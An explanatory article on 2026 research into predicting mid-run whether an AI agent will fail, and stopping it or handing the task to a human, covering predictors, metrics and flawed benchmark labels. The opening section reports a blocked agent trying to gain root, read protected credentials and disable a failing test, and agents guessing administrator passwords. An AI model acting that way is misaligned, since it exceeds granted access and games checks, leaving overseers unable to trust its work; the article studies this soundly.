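# Stopping AI agents, or handing them to a human, when predicted task success is low

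## What does it mean to stop an agent on a predicted failure?

Stopping an AI agent on a predicted failure means estimating, while it is still working, how likely it is to succeed, and ending the attempt or passing the task to someone else when the estimate gets low. An AI agent is a language model that works on a task in steps. At each step the model issues an action, such as a shell command, a file edit or a web search. The surrounding software carries out the action and returns the output, which the model reads before it picks the next action. This repeats until the agent submits a result or reaches a limit. One attempt at a task is called a run, and the part of the run so far is the prefix. Many runs fail, often after hours of work. Statisticians have long studied classifiers that may decline to answer, but the work on agents is mostly from 2026.

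*Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which an agent built on Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash had to fix a bug in sqlparse, a Python library for parsing SQL. The researchers had made the source folder read-only and given it to the root account. The agent tried to edit the code and failed, then checked who owned the file and tried to change the permissions, which also failed. By step 5 it had enough evidence to conclude that only a person with higher privileges could unblock the work. It still retried the write, tried to gain root access and read protected credentials, edited a throwaway copy, and disabled the failing test. It stopped only when its budget of 80 steps ran out.

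This case is clearer than most because Chen and colleagues planted the obstacle and could mark the step at which the agent had seen enough evidence of it. A run that fails because of a subtly wrong patch may have no such step. But agents commonly continue despite such evidence. Across eight frontier models, on tasks that needed outside help, 98.6% of runs collected enough evidence to show that they needed it, and 33.5% still ran until a limit cut them off.

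Failing runs tend to use a larger share of tokens than their share of runs. At each step the model may have to reread the whole history. If every step adds the same amount of text, total reading grows with the square of the run's length. An 80-step run then takes about four times as much reading as a 40-step run, and in the sqlparse run over 99% of the reading would have come after step 5. Discounts for cached text reduce the effect on price. Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) note in *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* that failing runs also tend to be longer, with more looping and repeated exploration. They tested a monitor on Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model, with tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 GitHub issues that human reviewers had checked. At a setting meant to stop about 5% of would-be successes, the monitor stopped 13.4% of runs and saved 20.4% of all tokens, even though each stopped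 run had already used some tokens.

*EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) lists a cost of $715 to $935 for one pass of a frontier model over those 500 issues, or $1.43 to $1.87 per issue, and development teams repeat such passes dozens of times. Running an agent on a laptop drains the battery and generates heat. *AgentStop* (Pham, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2026) reports a coding run of about ten minutes and more than 30 model calls that heated the graphics processor to nearly 95°C. A stuck agent can also do damage. Chen and colleagues saw agents guess administrator passwords and switch off tests, and every unsafe request they detected came after the agent had enough evidence that it was blocked.

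### The predictor and the trigger

A success predictor is a learned model that reads the prefix and returns one number:

p_t = P(success | prefix up to step t)

The trigger is a rule to act at the first check where p_t falls below a threshold τ. Each point where p_t is checked is called a gate. *StopLoss* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) places gates after steps 5, 8, 11 and so on. *Doomed from the Start* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) places one after each of the first six rounds, while Pham and colleagues check once, at a step they fix beforehand. Several of these systems output the probability of failure, 1 − p_t, and act when it gets too high, which is the same rule.

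"Success" means that the run would pass its final check, usually a set of hidden tests, if the same agent carried on. Because p_t is a forecast for that agent on that run, someone else might still be able to do the task when p_t is low. Liang and colleagues caution that even a run labeled as failing might have recovered if it had continued differently.

If p_t is a calibrated probability, runs with a score of 0.7 succeed about 70% of the time. But many predictors only rank runs from less to more promising. A ranking is enough for a trigger, provided that someone sets the threshold from data and does not read the raw score as a percentage.

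### What can happen when it fires

The simplest response is to abort, which ends the run without another attempt and saves the remaining computation. A restart has the same model begin again, and Wang and colleagues also give the new run the old run's code edits, which it can use or discard. A hand-off passes the task to a stronger, more expensive model or to a human. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, agents could choose to hand off by calling a tool that ended the run and filed a ticket describing the obstacle, the evidence for it and the help needed. A system can also let the agent finish and then withhold the answer. This saves no computation, but it avoids presenting a probable failure to the user as finished work.

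A step budget is cruder because it ends the run after a fixed number of steps, tokens or dollars, whatever the state of the work. An 80-step budget stops a run that would have passed at step 81 as well as one that has been stuck since step 5. Some budget tools make forecasts, but as Liang and colleagues point out, they forecast whether the run will finish within the limit. For a success predictor, a slow and expensive run that finally passes is a success. In practice people use both a predictor and a budget. All the runs that Liang and colleagues collected were capped at 100 turns and two hours.

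Agents also stop on their own by declaring a task done, but this is weak evidence that the task is done. In *Long-Horizon Scaling* (2026), 65.6% of runs on AutoLab, a benchmark that gives agents long budgets, ended because the agent stopped, at a median of 32% of the budget. The agents stopped after submitting work rather than when progress stalled. On the study's two benchmarks, the last submission improved on all previous ones in 26% and 30% of cases, compared with 47% and 44% for earlier submissions in the same runs. A tool for requesting help is useful only if the agent uses it, and Chen and colleagues found that Qwen3-Coder-30B rarely did. An external trigger does not depend on the agent noticing that it is in trouble.

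### Four outcomes

A trigger may or may not fire, and the run may fail or succeed if left to finish, so there are four possible outcomes. The counts below come from Liang and colleagues, who ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna on 213 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a costlier coding benchmark, with monitors built on Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. They had set the threshold so that it would stop at most 5% of successful runs on a different collection of tasks.

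| | Run would have failed (69) | Run would have succeeded (144) |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger fires (72) | Failure caught: 35 | False alarm: 37 |
| Trigger stays silent (141) | Failure missed: 34 | Success left alone: 107 |

Nobody could fill in this table from live use, because once a run is stopped, there is no way to see whether it would have succeeded. Liang and colleagues let every run finish, then replayed the records to see where the trigger would have fired. In deployment, operators can't distinguish false alarms from correctly predicted failures, or tell how many successful runs they are losing, unless they let some of the flagged runs continue.

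The standard measures are all ratios of these cells.

| Measure | Calculation | Value here | Other names |
|---|---|---|---|
| False-alarm rate | false alarms ÷ would-be successes | 37/144 = 25.7% | false-positive rate (Wang and colleagues); false-kill rate (Liang and colleagues); task utility drop (Pham and colleagues) |
| Retained-success rate | successes left alone ÷ would-be successes | 107/144 = 74.3% | recall (Ruan and colleagues) |
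| Failure recall | failures caught ÷ would-be failures | 35/69 = 50.7% | recall (Wang and colleagues); failure capture (Liang and colleagues) |
| Alarm precision | failures caught ÷ all alarms | 35/72 = 48.6% | precision |
| Coverage | runs allowed to finish ÷ all runs | 141/213 = 66.2% | |
| Selective risk | failures missed ÷ runs allowed to finish | 34/141 = 24.1% | |

A run that would have succeeded is retained only if it passes every gate, so failing one gate out of ten is a false alarm.

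Papers define "recall" and "coverage" differently. Ruan and colleagues use "recall" for the share of successful runs that are not stopped, so 90% recall in their paper means stopping one in ten runs that would have succeeded. In the paper by Wang and colleagues, 90% recall would mean catching nine in ten failures. "Coverage" in the older literature is the share of cases that the system goes on to answer, while Shi and colleagues use it for the share of runs they halt.

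In this example, slightly more than half of the alarms were false. The trigger reduced the number of solved tasks from 144 to 107, but it also cut total spending by almost half, so the cost per solved task fell by 30.9%. Whether the savings justify solving fewer tasks depends on how much a solved task is worth.

Alarm precision also depends heavily on how often the agent fails. If a trigger catches 30% of failures and stops 5% of successes, 86% of its alarms are correct when the agent fails half of its tasks, but only 40% are correct when the agent fails one task in ten. A trigger that looked reliable on a weak agent can therefore raise mostly false alarms on a better one, even if its error rates stay the same.

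All of these figures depend on the threshold, but the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not. It is the probability that the predictor gives a randomly chosen success a better score than a randomly chosen failure. Chance gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUROC measures how well the predictor ranks runs, but not where the threshold falls among them. On a version of the AUROC that compares moments at similar spending, the same monitors reached 0.620 on SWE-bench Pro and 0.612 on SWE-bench Verified. Yet with the same threshold, they caught 50.7% of failures on Pro and only 5.9% on Verified, where they stopped 1.0% of successes.

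A predictor can also achieve a good AUROC by recognizing hard tasks, even if it cannot detect whether the current attempt is going wrong. Restarting makes sense after a wrong turn but wastes money if the model cannot do the task. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) examines this distinction by comparing successes and failures of the same model on the same task. In *Divergent Paths*, Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026) fitted simple classifiers to individual tasks and predicted the outcomes of held-out runs with an AUROC of up to 0.95. This method requires earlier runs of the same task, which are not available for a new task.

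### From the reject option to agent triggers

In papers from 1957 and 1970, Chow studied when a pattern-recognition system should reject an input instead of guessing. Roughly, it should reject when the expected loss from an error is greater than the loss from a rejection. Chow assumed that the probabilities were known. The 2021 survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* warns that the rule is not appropriate when the confidence scores are estimated from data, as they are in every agent trigger.

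El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, adopted the name "selective classification" for this setting and analyzed the trade-off between coverage and risk, in which a classifier can make fewer errors by answering less often. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, applied the idea to deep networks, using a threshold on the network's confidence to keep the error rate under a limit the user chooses. On ImageNet, a large image-recognition test, their network answered almost 60% of the images, and they could guarantee with 99.9% confidence that the right label was among its top five guesses for at least 98% of those. As an example of a hand-off, they described a self-driving system that recognizes a situation it cannot handle and alerts the driver to take over.

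*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) deals with actions instead of labels. In one example, a robot is told to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there are several bowls on the counter, one of them metal. It uses a statistical test to narrow its options and asks a human if more than one is left. The robot is unsure about its next action, whereas a trigger for stopping an agent has to estimate from a partial record whether the whole run is still worth continuing, often after the agent has spent money and changed files.

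The 2026 systems stop agents for different reasons. Pham and colleagues wanted to save energy on consumer devices, and Ruan and colleagues wanted to save computation without losing more than a chosen share of successes. Wang and colleagues also use the alarm to start a second attempt. Shi and colleagues want cheaper benchmark scores, so their system also halts runs that it predicts will succeed. In one 45-step run they describe, the agent made its only change to the source code, the correct one, at step 23. Gill and colleagues stop runs during model training, cutting computation by up to 47.3%. Liang and colleagues judge a trigger by the cost per task the agent still solves, including the cost of running the monitor.

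## What does the predictor read, and how is it trained?

A success predictor learns from finished runs with known outcomes. Developers have an agent attempt at least a few hundred tasks, record everything it does, and grade the results, usually with automated tests. Pham and colleagues worked with 500 coding runs, while Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) gathered more than 62,000 from four benchmarks for *PrefixGuard*. Predictors differ mostly in which part of the record they read. Some use the probabilities the model assigned to its own words, and others use the text of the actions and their results. Ruan and colleagues use the model's hidden states, the internal numbers it computes while writing.

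### From finished runs to training examples

In live use the predictor has only a prefix of the run, meaning the steps so far, so it has to train on prefixes too. Cutting a failed 40-step run after every step gives 40 prefixes. The simplest method labels all 40 "failed", so nobody has to judge individual steps.

Some of these labels look unfair. If an agent opened the right file at step 2 and broke the code at step 30, its prefix at step 2 still counts as a failure. But successful runs open the same file at step 2, and their prefixes have the opposite label. Training usually minimizes the binary cross-entropy,

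loss(p, y) = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)],

where p is the predicted probability of success and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. If 60% of the runs that begin in a certain way succeed, the average loss on those prefixes is lowest at p = 0.6. With enough runs, the predictor therefore learns to be unsure early on and more confident once successes and failures start to look different.

Huang and colleagues also train on a narrower label. They choose a warning horizon H and mark a prefix as positive only if the run fails and at most H steps remain. With H = 3, a failing 40-step run has four positive prefixes, at steps 37 to 40, and the first 36 count as negative even if the agent was already failing. An infinite horizon gives the same result as the simple label. A short horizon can warn an operator of imminent failure, but it saves little computation because the agent has already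 used most of it by then.

Long runs need some care. The prefixes of one run are near-copies of each other, so a 100-step run supplies ten times as many examples as a 10-step run without containing ten times as much information. Failing runs also tend to be longer. In the test data from τ²-Bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, 34% of runs failed, but they supplied 43% of the prefixes. Huang and colleagues therefore average the loss within each run first, so that every run has the same total weight:

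L = average over runs of [(1/T) × sum of loss(p_t, y_t) over the run's T steps]

This weighting can skew the forecasts. Suppose that half of all runs fail, that failures last 60 steps and successes 20, and that all runs look alike at step 1. The correct forecast at step 1 is 50%, but each step of a successful run has three times the weight of a step of a failed run, so training pushes the forecast up to 75%. Such scores need recalibrating before anyone reads them as probabilities. Pham and colleagues avoid this problem by training a separate classifier for each step, using one example from each run.

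The developer then sets some runs aside for testing. Wang and colleagues ran their agent 11 times on each of 500 GitHub issues. They split the data by issue, with 350 for training, 50 for validation and 100 for testing, so that all 11 runs of an issue stayed together. If runs of the same issue had been in both the training and test data, the predictor could have matched a test run to its issue and based its prediction on how often the agent had solved that issue in training.

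Huang and colleagues split their data by run instead, so all 392 tasks from τ²-Bench and all 89 from TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, appear in both the training and test data. They acknowledge that they have not measured performance on unseen tasks. Their results are relevant to an agent that repeats a known set of jobs, but may be too optimistic for one that gets a new job each time.

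### Token probabilities

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each token it picks. A low probability means that other continuations were also plausible. AgentStop, the predictor by Pham and colleagues, uses the ten lowest token probabilities from each step. Most tokens are predictable, so an average could hide the few uncertain ones. AgentStop also uses the number of tokens in each step and the overlap between neighboring steps, measured as the length of the longest sequence they share divided by the length of the earlier step. A high overlap suggests that the agent is repeating itself. By step 5, these inputs total about 60 numbers.

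The numbers go into gradient-boosted decision trees, a method that adds up the outputs of many small trees, each fitted to the errors of the earlier ones. The two or three lowest probabilities in each step usually mattered most to the prediction. One prediction uses less than 0.01 milliwatt-hours, compared with about 3,000 for a failed coding run on the laptop in the study.

With agents built on 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 models, AgentStop reached an AUROC of 0.6 to 0.7 in the first several steps, both on web research questions and on SWE-bench Verified. An AUROC in that range means it ranks runs only weakly, but a trigger only has to find the runs that look worst. Pham and colleagues report that it cut wasted energy by 15% to 20% while losing less than 5% of successes. They count energy as wasted if it was used on a run that failed or on one that would have succeeded if the trigger hadn't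 stopped it, so stopping runs too eagerly can increase waste.

On FRAMES, a set of questions that require several documents, a single check after step 5 cut waste by 22.0%, and accuracy fell from 0.62 to 0.61. Giving the agent a tool to quit by itself cut waste by 17.1% and lowered accuracy to 0.58. The coding result is less certain because the agent solved only 94 of 500 issues, so losing 5% of the solved issues means losing fewer than five runs. Also, 81% of runs failed, so stopping runs at random would have been right about four times out of five.

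AgentStop did not work on Qwen3-1.7B, a much smaller model. Its predictions were no better than chance because successful and failing runs had similar token probabilities. Pham and colleagues suggest that the larger model's token probabilities reflect its confidence more clearly. A predictor trained on one of these models also failed on the other, so a developer who switches models should expect to collect new runs and train again. A predictor trained on FRAMES did transfer to SimpleQA, a set of easier factual questions, where its AUROC of 0.66 was similar to that of a predictor trained on SimpleQA directly. The method can't be used with the many commercial services that don't reveal token probabilities.

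Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, extract more from the same source. They compute 48 numbers from the token probabilities of a whole run. These describe how confidence changes from step to step, how much it varies within a step, what it was in the first and last steps, and how long the run was. A logistic regression turns them into one probability:

p = σ(w · x + b)

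Here x holds the 48 numbers, w and b are learned weights, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A penalty keeps the weights small or sets many of them to zero. The model is simple because, with 100 to 400 training runs, neural networks that read the raw sequence of probabilities had higher errors and varied much more.

Zhang and colleagues mainly wanted calibrated probabilities. To measure expected calibration error, they group runs by predicted probability and average the gap between predicted and actual success rates across the groups. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the error was 0.424 when they used the average token probability of the last step and 0.102 with their method, while the AUROC rose from 0.614 to 0.706. On Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard question set, the calibration error fell from 0.686 to 0.031, but the AUROC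 only rose from 0.604 to 0.644. Calibration error can be low even when a predictor ranks runs poorly. For example, a predictor that gives every run the average success rate has almost no calibration error, but its AUROC is 0.5 and it can't help decide which run to stop.

Calibration also transfers to new datasets less well than ranking does. When Zhang and colleagues trained on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions, and tested on Humanity's Last Exam, the AUROC was 0.645, the same as when they trained on Humanity's Last Exam itself. But the calibration error was 0.504 instead of 0.031. Training on seven datasets worked better. On GAIA, a held-out benchmark of assistant tasks, the calibration error was 0.118, lower than the 0.142 from training on GAIA itself, although the AUROC was also lower (0.647 against 0.686).

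The main problem with using these features in a live trigger is that they describe a finished run. On GPQA, the most informative features came from the first step and especially the last, which has not happened yet when a trigger has to act. The method is better suited to deciding whether to show the user a completed answer.

### Actions and their results

The text of a run contains evidence that token probabilities miss, such as a failed command or an edit to the wrong file. PrefixGuard, the monitor by Huang and colleagues, first converts each step into a record with fields for the action, the tool, its arguments, the result and the status. A language model proposes once how to extract these fields, and ordinary software then does the extraction. The monitor turns each record into a list of weights for words and word pairs, which a small network uses to sort the step into one of 16 event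 types, or 32 for TerminalBench. Training forms these types according to what helps predict failure, so nobody defines them in advance.

The event probabilities go into a gated recurrent unit, a small network that keeps a fixed-size summary of the run and updates it at each step. The same event can therefore affect the prediction differently depending on what happened earlier, and the computation per step stays constant as the run grows.

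Huang and colleagues set the threshold on separate successful runs, aiming for a false-alarm rate of 10%. Averaged over the warning horizons, failure recall ranged from 56.1% on WebArena, a set of browser tasks, to 93.0% on τ²-Bench. With an infinite horizon, which is closest to the question a stopping trigger has to answer, the results were:

| Benchmark | Failure recall | Actual false-alarm rate | Average share of a failing run left at the alarm |
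|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 65.7% | 9.1% | 40.1% |
| τ²-Bench | 87.8% | 10.8% | 55.3% |
| SkillsBench | 69.6% | 10.1% | 56.0% |
| TerminalBench | 87.9% | 10.9% | 62.3% |

The last column counts a missed failure as zero. On τ²-Bench, the actual false-alarm rate was above 10% at every horizon and reached 13.1%, so the 93.0% recall came with slightly more false alarms than the target suggests.

Recall is also of little use without the timing, because an alarm just before the end of a run counts as a catch even though it saves very little. With a horizon of three steps, PrefixGuard caught 74.1% of failures on SkillsBench, but on average only 5.9% of the run remained at the alarm. A simple detector that flags unusual counts of activity caught every failing run on three of the benchmarks, with 4% to 8% of the run left.

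The inputs seem to matter more than the network. Huang and colleagues compared methods by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average precision over all thresholds. A recurrent network that received only tool names and status codes scored 12.0 to 21.9 points lower than PrefixGuard. But scores rose by 0.4 to 2.4 points when the network received the word weights directly instead of the event types. PrefixGuard still uses event types so that a person can inspect a run as a path through a small diagram. In only 9 of 24 comparisons did PrefixGuard beat a network that averaged all the steps and ignored their order.

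FailFast, the monitor by Wang and colleagues, reads the text more directly. It is a language model with 0.6 billion parameters that uses about 2 GB of graphics memory. Its input contains the issue and the agent's last eight steps, including the agent's thoughts, commands and their output. The most recent step that changed the code stays in the input even if it is older than that. The whole input is at most 4,096 tokens.

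One pass-or-fail label at the end of a long run provides little guidance about step 15, so Wang and colleagues added progress labels. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* describes the two sets of tests that grade each issue. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the original code and should pass after the fix, while pass-to-pass tests check that the fix broke nothing else. To get the progress labels, Wang and colleagues replayed each run's commands in a fresh copy of the project and ran the tests on the intermediate patches. If an edit at step 12 makes one of four fail-to-pass tests pass, the label rises from 0 to 0.25 and stays there until the next valid edit. If the agent undoes its changes, the label returns to 0. These tests aren't available in live use, so FailFast has to estimate progress from the text.

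With the weights they settled on, the loss is

L = loss(s, y) + 0.5 × loss(a, g) + 0.25 × [−log σ(s₊ − s₋)].

In the first term, s is the predicted success and y is the final outcome. In the second, a is the predicted share of fail-to-pass tests that pass and g is the real share. The third term compares a successful and a failed run of the same issue at a similar stage, and penalizes the model unless the successful run gets the higher score. Because both runs attempt the same issue, its difficulty can't explain the difference between them. Wang and colleagues also tried a term for pass-to-pass tests but dropped it because it did not help.

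The progress labels helped mainly when false alarms had to be rare. On runs by Qwen3.5-9B, they raised failure recall from 35.5% to 41.7% at a false-alarm rate of 5%. At a 10% rate the gain was 0.4 points, and at a 25% rate the labels lowered recall from 72.2% to 70.3%.

A second, simpler model combines the success score, the progress estimate and the share of the 100-step limit already used. FailFast ignores the first 20 steps, where its scores are noisy, and stops the run only after several bad scores, either in total or in a row. Wang and colleagues tuned this rule on predictions for the test issues themselves, which could have inflated the results, but a stricter cross-check gave nearly the same performance.

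On runs by Qwen3.6-27B, at a false-alarm rate of 15%, the full monitor caught 58.1% of failures. That fell to 48.5% without the issue text and 44.9% without the recent steps. The recent steps therefore matter most, but a monitor that doesn't see them still catches many failures, probably from the difficulty of the issue and the length of the run. A larger monitor with 4 billion parameters caught only 47.3%. Training the full monitor on 11 runs per issue instead of three raised its recall from 49.7% to 58.1%.

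Since FailFast needs only text, it also works with models whose token probabilities are hidden. After training on Qwen3.6-27B alone, it caught 22.7% of failures by Google's Gemini 3 Flash, compared with 30.5% of Qwen's, at a target false-alarm rate of 5%.

### Monitors that need no failed runs

A new deployment may not have a collection of labeled failures. Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, trained monitors on healthy runs alone. The main one converts each step into a few dozen numbers about its text, token probabilities and tool use, and learns to predict the next step's numbers. The further a step is from the prediction, the higher its surprise score q_t. One odd step is not a reason to stop, so the monitor adds up the surprise over time:

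S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + z(q_t) − κ)

Here z(q_t) is the surprise relative to healthy runs, and κ is a fixed amount subtracted at every step. S_t drifts back to zero while the run looks normal and grows if the run stays unusual. The threshold is a level that only 5% of held-out healthy runs reach.

*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* reports that its monitor caught 71% of failures at a 5% false-alarm budget, with an AUROC of 0.872. But Dubey caused most of these failures on purpose, for example by making an agent loop or corrupting a tool's output. On a smaller set of naturally occurring failures, the AUROC was 0.31 to 0.42, which is worse than chance. The monitor detects unusual behavior, and an agent can make an ordinary mistake while behaving normally.

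The threshold also transfers poorly to new models and data. When Dubey fitted the monitor to one model and applied it to another, the AUROC was 0.527 and 75% of healthy runs set off the alarm. Refitting it on healthy runs of the new model restored the AUROC to 0.885. On runs collected by another research group, the AUROC was a decent 0.745, but the monitor caught only 4.8% of failures at the 5% budget, about as many as random alarms would catch. This was partly because 61% of the failures ended within three steps of going wrong, which left little time for surprise to build up.

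For some tasks, a direct check worked better than forecasting. When an agent had to report a total, Dubey recalculated it from the tool results the agent had received. This caught 60% of failures and flagged none of the 63 healthy runs, while the monitor caught 54% of failures and flagged 17% of healthy runs. The check only works for answers that software can recompute.

Another option is to show the prefix to a general-purpose language model and ask how likely the run is to fail. Huang and colleagues tried this with DeepSeek-V4-Pro and a horizon of three steps. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve. Random scores would give an area equal to the share of prefixes that are positive.

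| Benchmark | Random scores | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | PrefixGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 0.298 | 0.450 | 0.836 |
| τ²-Bench | 0.087 | 0.396 | 0.699 |
| SkillsBench | 0.087 | 0.080 | 0.591 |
| TerminalBench | 0.070 | 0.107 | 0.556 |

The judge did far worse than the trained monitor on every benchmark, and on SkillsBench it was no better than chance. But the test put the judge at a disadvantage, because predicting whether a run will fail within three more steps depends on knowing when the run will end, and a trained monitor can learn when runs of that kind usually end. The samples were also small. Of 200 prefixes from SkillsBench, only about 17 would have been positive.

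Dubey got a better result by asking Gemini 2.5 Flash to spot failures in 161 prompts. Gemini caught 54.8% of them and raised false alarms on 5.2% of healthy cases. It caught every agent that had drifted from its goal but only 18% of the cases with corrupted context, while the healthy-run monitor caught all the corrupted-context cases. An LLM judge may therefore be useful alongside the monitor, although every check requires another model call.

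### When the labels are wrong

For a coding agent, "failed" means that the patch failed hidden tests, and sometimes the tests are at fault. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, February 2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required implementation details that the description did not mention. One test imports a function called get_annotation, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that nobody had asked for. For example, one problem's tests cover three bugs, only one of which is in the description.

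To see how this affects a predictor, let p be the true probability that a run ends in correct work. Suppose the tests reject a share a of correct results and accept a share b of wrong ones. The predictor then learns

p′ = p(1 − a) + (1 − p)b.

If a is 0.2 and b is 0, a run with an 80% chance of being correct scores 0.64. This would do limited harm if the error rates were the same for every task, because better runs would still score higher as long as a + b is below 1. But the errors are concentrated in particular tasks. On the get_annotation problem, a is close to 1, so even an excellent run scores near zero and ranks below a mediocre run on a problem with sound tests.

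A monitor that reads the issue can learn to recognize descriptions that leave out what the tests require. Stopping those runs is correct on the benchmark because they would fail the tests, but it is a false alarm for a user who wanted the bug fixed. The evaluation doesn't reveal these false alarms because the test labels contain the same errors, so the stopped runs are scored as caught failures.

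The audit found about 82 flawed problems, or 16% of the 500 in SWE-bench Verified. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, Qwen3.6-27B failed about a third of its runs. If it always failed on flawed problems, those problems would account for around half of its failures. The share of failures that are mislabeled is probably well below half, since agents sometimes pass flawed tests and many rejected patches really are wrong. But it could still be large enough to distort what a predictor learns.

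The progress labels in FailFast come from the same tests, so they have the same problem. On the get_annotation issue, a good patch that used a different function name would be labeled as making no progress. Comparing runs of the same issue helps when every run fails, because an issue with no successful run drops out of the comparison term. But if one run happens to choose the right name, the comparison rewards it for a lucky guess.

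OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could reproduce some of the official fixes from memory. Runs on those tasks may succeed because the model has memorized the fix. A predictor trained on these runs could learn to detect signs of memorization, which would be of little use on a private codebase.

OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-bench Pro. It later audited that benchmark too and withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Some tests are too lenient, so an incomplete fix can pass. Human reviewers chose this as the most common problem for 9.4% of the benchmark. Liang and colleagues took their 213 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, so some of the outcomes they counted may be wrong in either direction.

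Labels for other kinds of tasks also contain errors. Zhang and colleagues used a language model to grade answers, and it agreed with human experts 90% to 95% of the time. In τ²-Bench, the grade depends on the outcome, so a run can pass even if the agent broke a rule along the way. Huang and colleagues checked 265 successful runs on retail tasks against five rules, such as not changing an order once its status forbids it, and found that the agent had broken at least one rule in 21 of them. A predictor trained on these labels learns to score such runs as successes.

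## How early can failure be seen?

Two 2026 studies seem to disagree about how early failure can be seen. Ruan and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, on a model's hidden states and predicted failure after the first round of a text game, with an AUROC of up to 0.86. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) followed agents through long web searches and found only weak signals until the agent was about to finish. A trigger can avoid most of a failing run if the first result holds for agents in general, but very little of it if the second does.

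### Confidence during a long search

Li and colleagues gave agents a search engine and a tool for reading web pages, with a limit of 80 tool calls. They used 200 questions from BrowseComp, whose answers are hard to find on the web, 289 from its Chinese counterpart BrowseComp-zh, and 157 text-only questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Five open-weight models, from Qwen3.5-27B to the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.6, attempted each question eight times, for a total of almost 26,000 runs. On BrowseComp the agents took 32 steps on average and got 32% of the answers right.

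Li and colleagues had the agent state its confidence from 0 to 100 with each tool call, and compared this number with four measures based on token probabilities. They averaged each signal's AUROC over 15 combinations of model and question set. No signal's average was above 0.60 halfway through the run, and all were below 0.70 at 90% of the run. At the last step, the average AUROC for stated confidence rose to 0.85. Using the lowest confidence so far instead of the latest only raised the halfway figure from 0.60 to 0.62, and classifiers that combined all five signals did no better than stated confidence alone.

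The next table shows what this means for a rule that predicts failure when confidence is below a threshold. The last column is a rough estimate based on the averages and the overall failure rate of 62%.

| Point in the run | Threshold | Alarm precision | Failure recall | Implied false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halfway | 0.8 | 0.68 | 0.62 | about 48% |
| Halfway | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.96 | about 88% |
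| Finish | 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.46 | about 4% |
| Finish | 0.9 | 0.88 | 0.76 | about 17% |

The halfway alarms are barely more precise than stopping runs at random, which would give a precision of 0.62. With a threshold of 0.9, the halfway alarm catches nearly every failure because it goes off on nearly every run.

The agents also looked very overconfident. Their average stated confidence was 77% halfway through a run and 65% at the end, but only 31% of the runs succeeded. However, the prompt in the main experiments asked how likely the next tool call was to return relevant information. An agent can correctly expect a useful search result in a run that later fails, so part of the gap between 77% and 31% arises because the two figures measure different things.

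The wording of the prompt doesn't explain the weak ranking, at least for Qwen3.5-122B-A10B. Li and colleagues tested that model on the two BrowseComp sets with two other prompts that asked for the probability of a correct final answer. The AUROC again stayed low for most of the run and rose sharply at the end.

Li and colleagues had GLM-5.1 read prefixes of BrowseComp runs by GLM-4.7 and look for signs of trouble, such as repeated failed searches. At halfway, this outside monitor predicted failure somewhat better than the agent's own confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.680 compared with 0.560. At the end of the run, confidence did better, with 0.933 compared with 0.806 for the monitor. So by halfway the record contained some evidence of failure that the agent's confidence did not reflect, though this was a single test with one agent on one benchmark.

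### Path switching

Li and colleagues attribute the weak early signal to path switching, where the agent drops one line of search and starts another. A low score in the middle of a run may reflect a search that the agent is about to abandon.

In one BrowseComp run, the agent had to name a headmaster who had taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. It first searched for headmasters who became ambassadors, and its confidence fell from 70% to 65%. It switched to the Nobel Prize clue at 60%, then combined the clues at 55%. That fourth search led it to the correct answer, Francis L. Bartels, and its confidence rose to 95%. A trigger that stops runs when confidence falls below 60% would have ended this one at the fourth search.

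To count switches, Li and colleagues searched the runs for 24 text patterns such as "let me try a different approach". They found at least one switch in 87% of BrowseComp runs, with an average of 8.5 per run. The share was 70% on BrowseComp-zh and 37% on Humanity's Last Exam. The patterns missed about a quarter of the switches that human annotators marked, so the real numbers are probably higher.

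Confidence became more informative after the last switch. The correlation between confidence and a correct answer stayed below 0.15 in the five steps before the switch and was 0.3 to 0.5 five steps after it. Harder questions involve more switching, which could have produced this pattern, so Li and colleagues also split GLM-4.7's BrowseComp questions by difficulty. On questions of medium difficulty, the AUROC rose from 0.539 just before the last switch to 0.821 five steps later. It also rose on easy and hard questions.

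This evidence fits the explanation but doesn't rule out a simpler one. Steps after the last switch are also closer to the end of the run, so confidence may improve because the agent is about to find an answer. A live monitor also can't use the pattern directly, because there is no way to know at the time of a switch whether another will follow.

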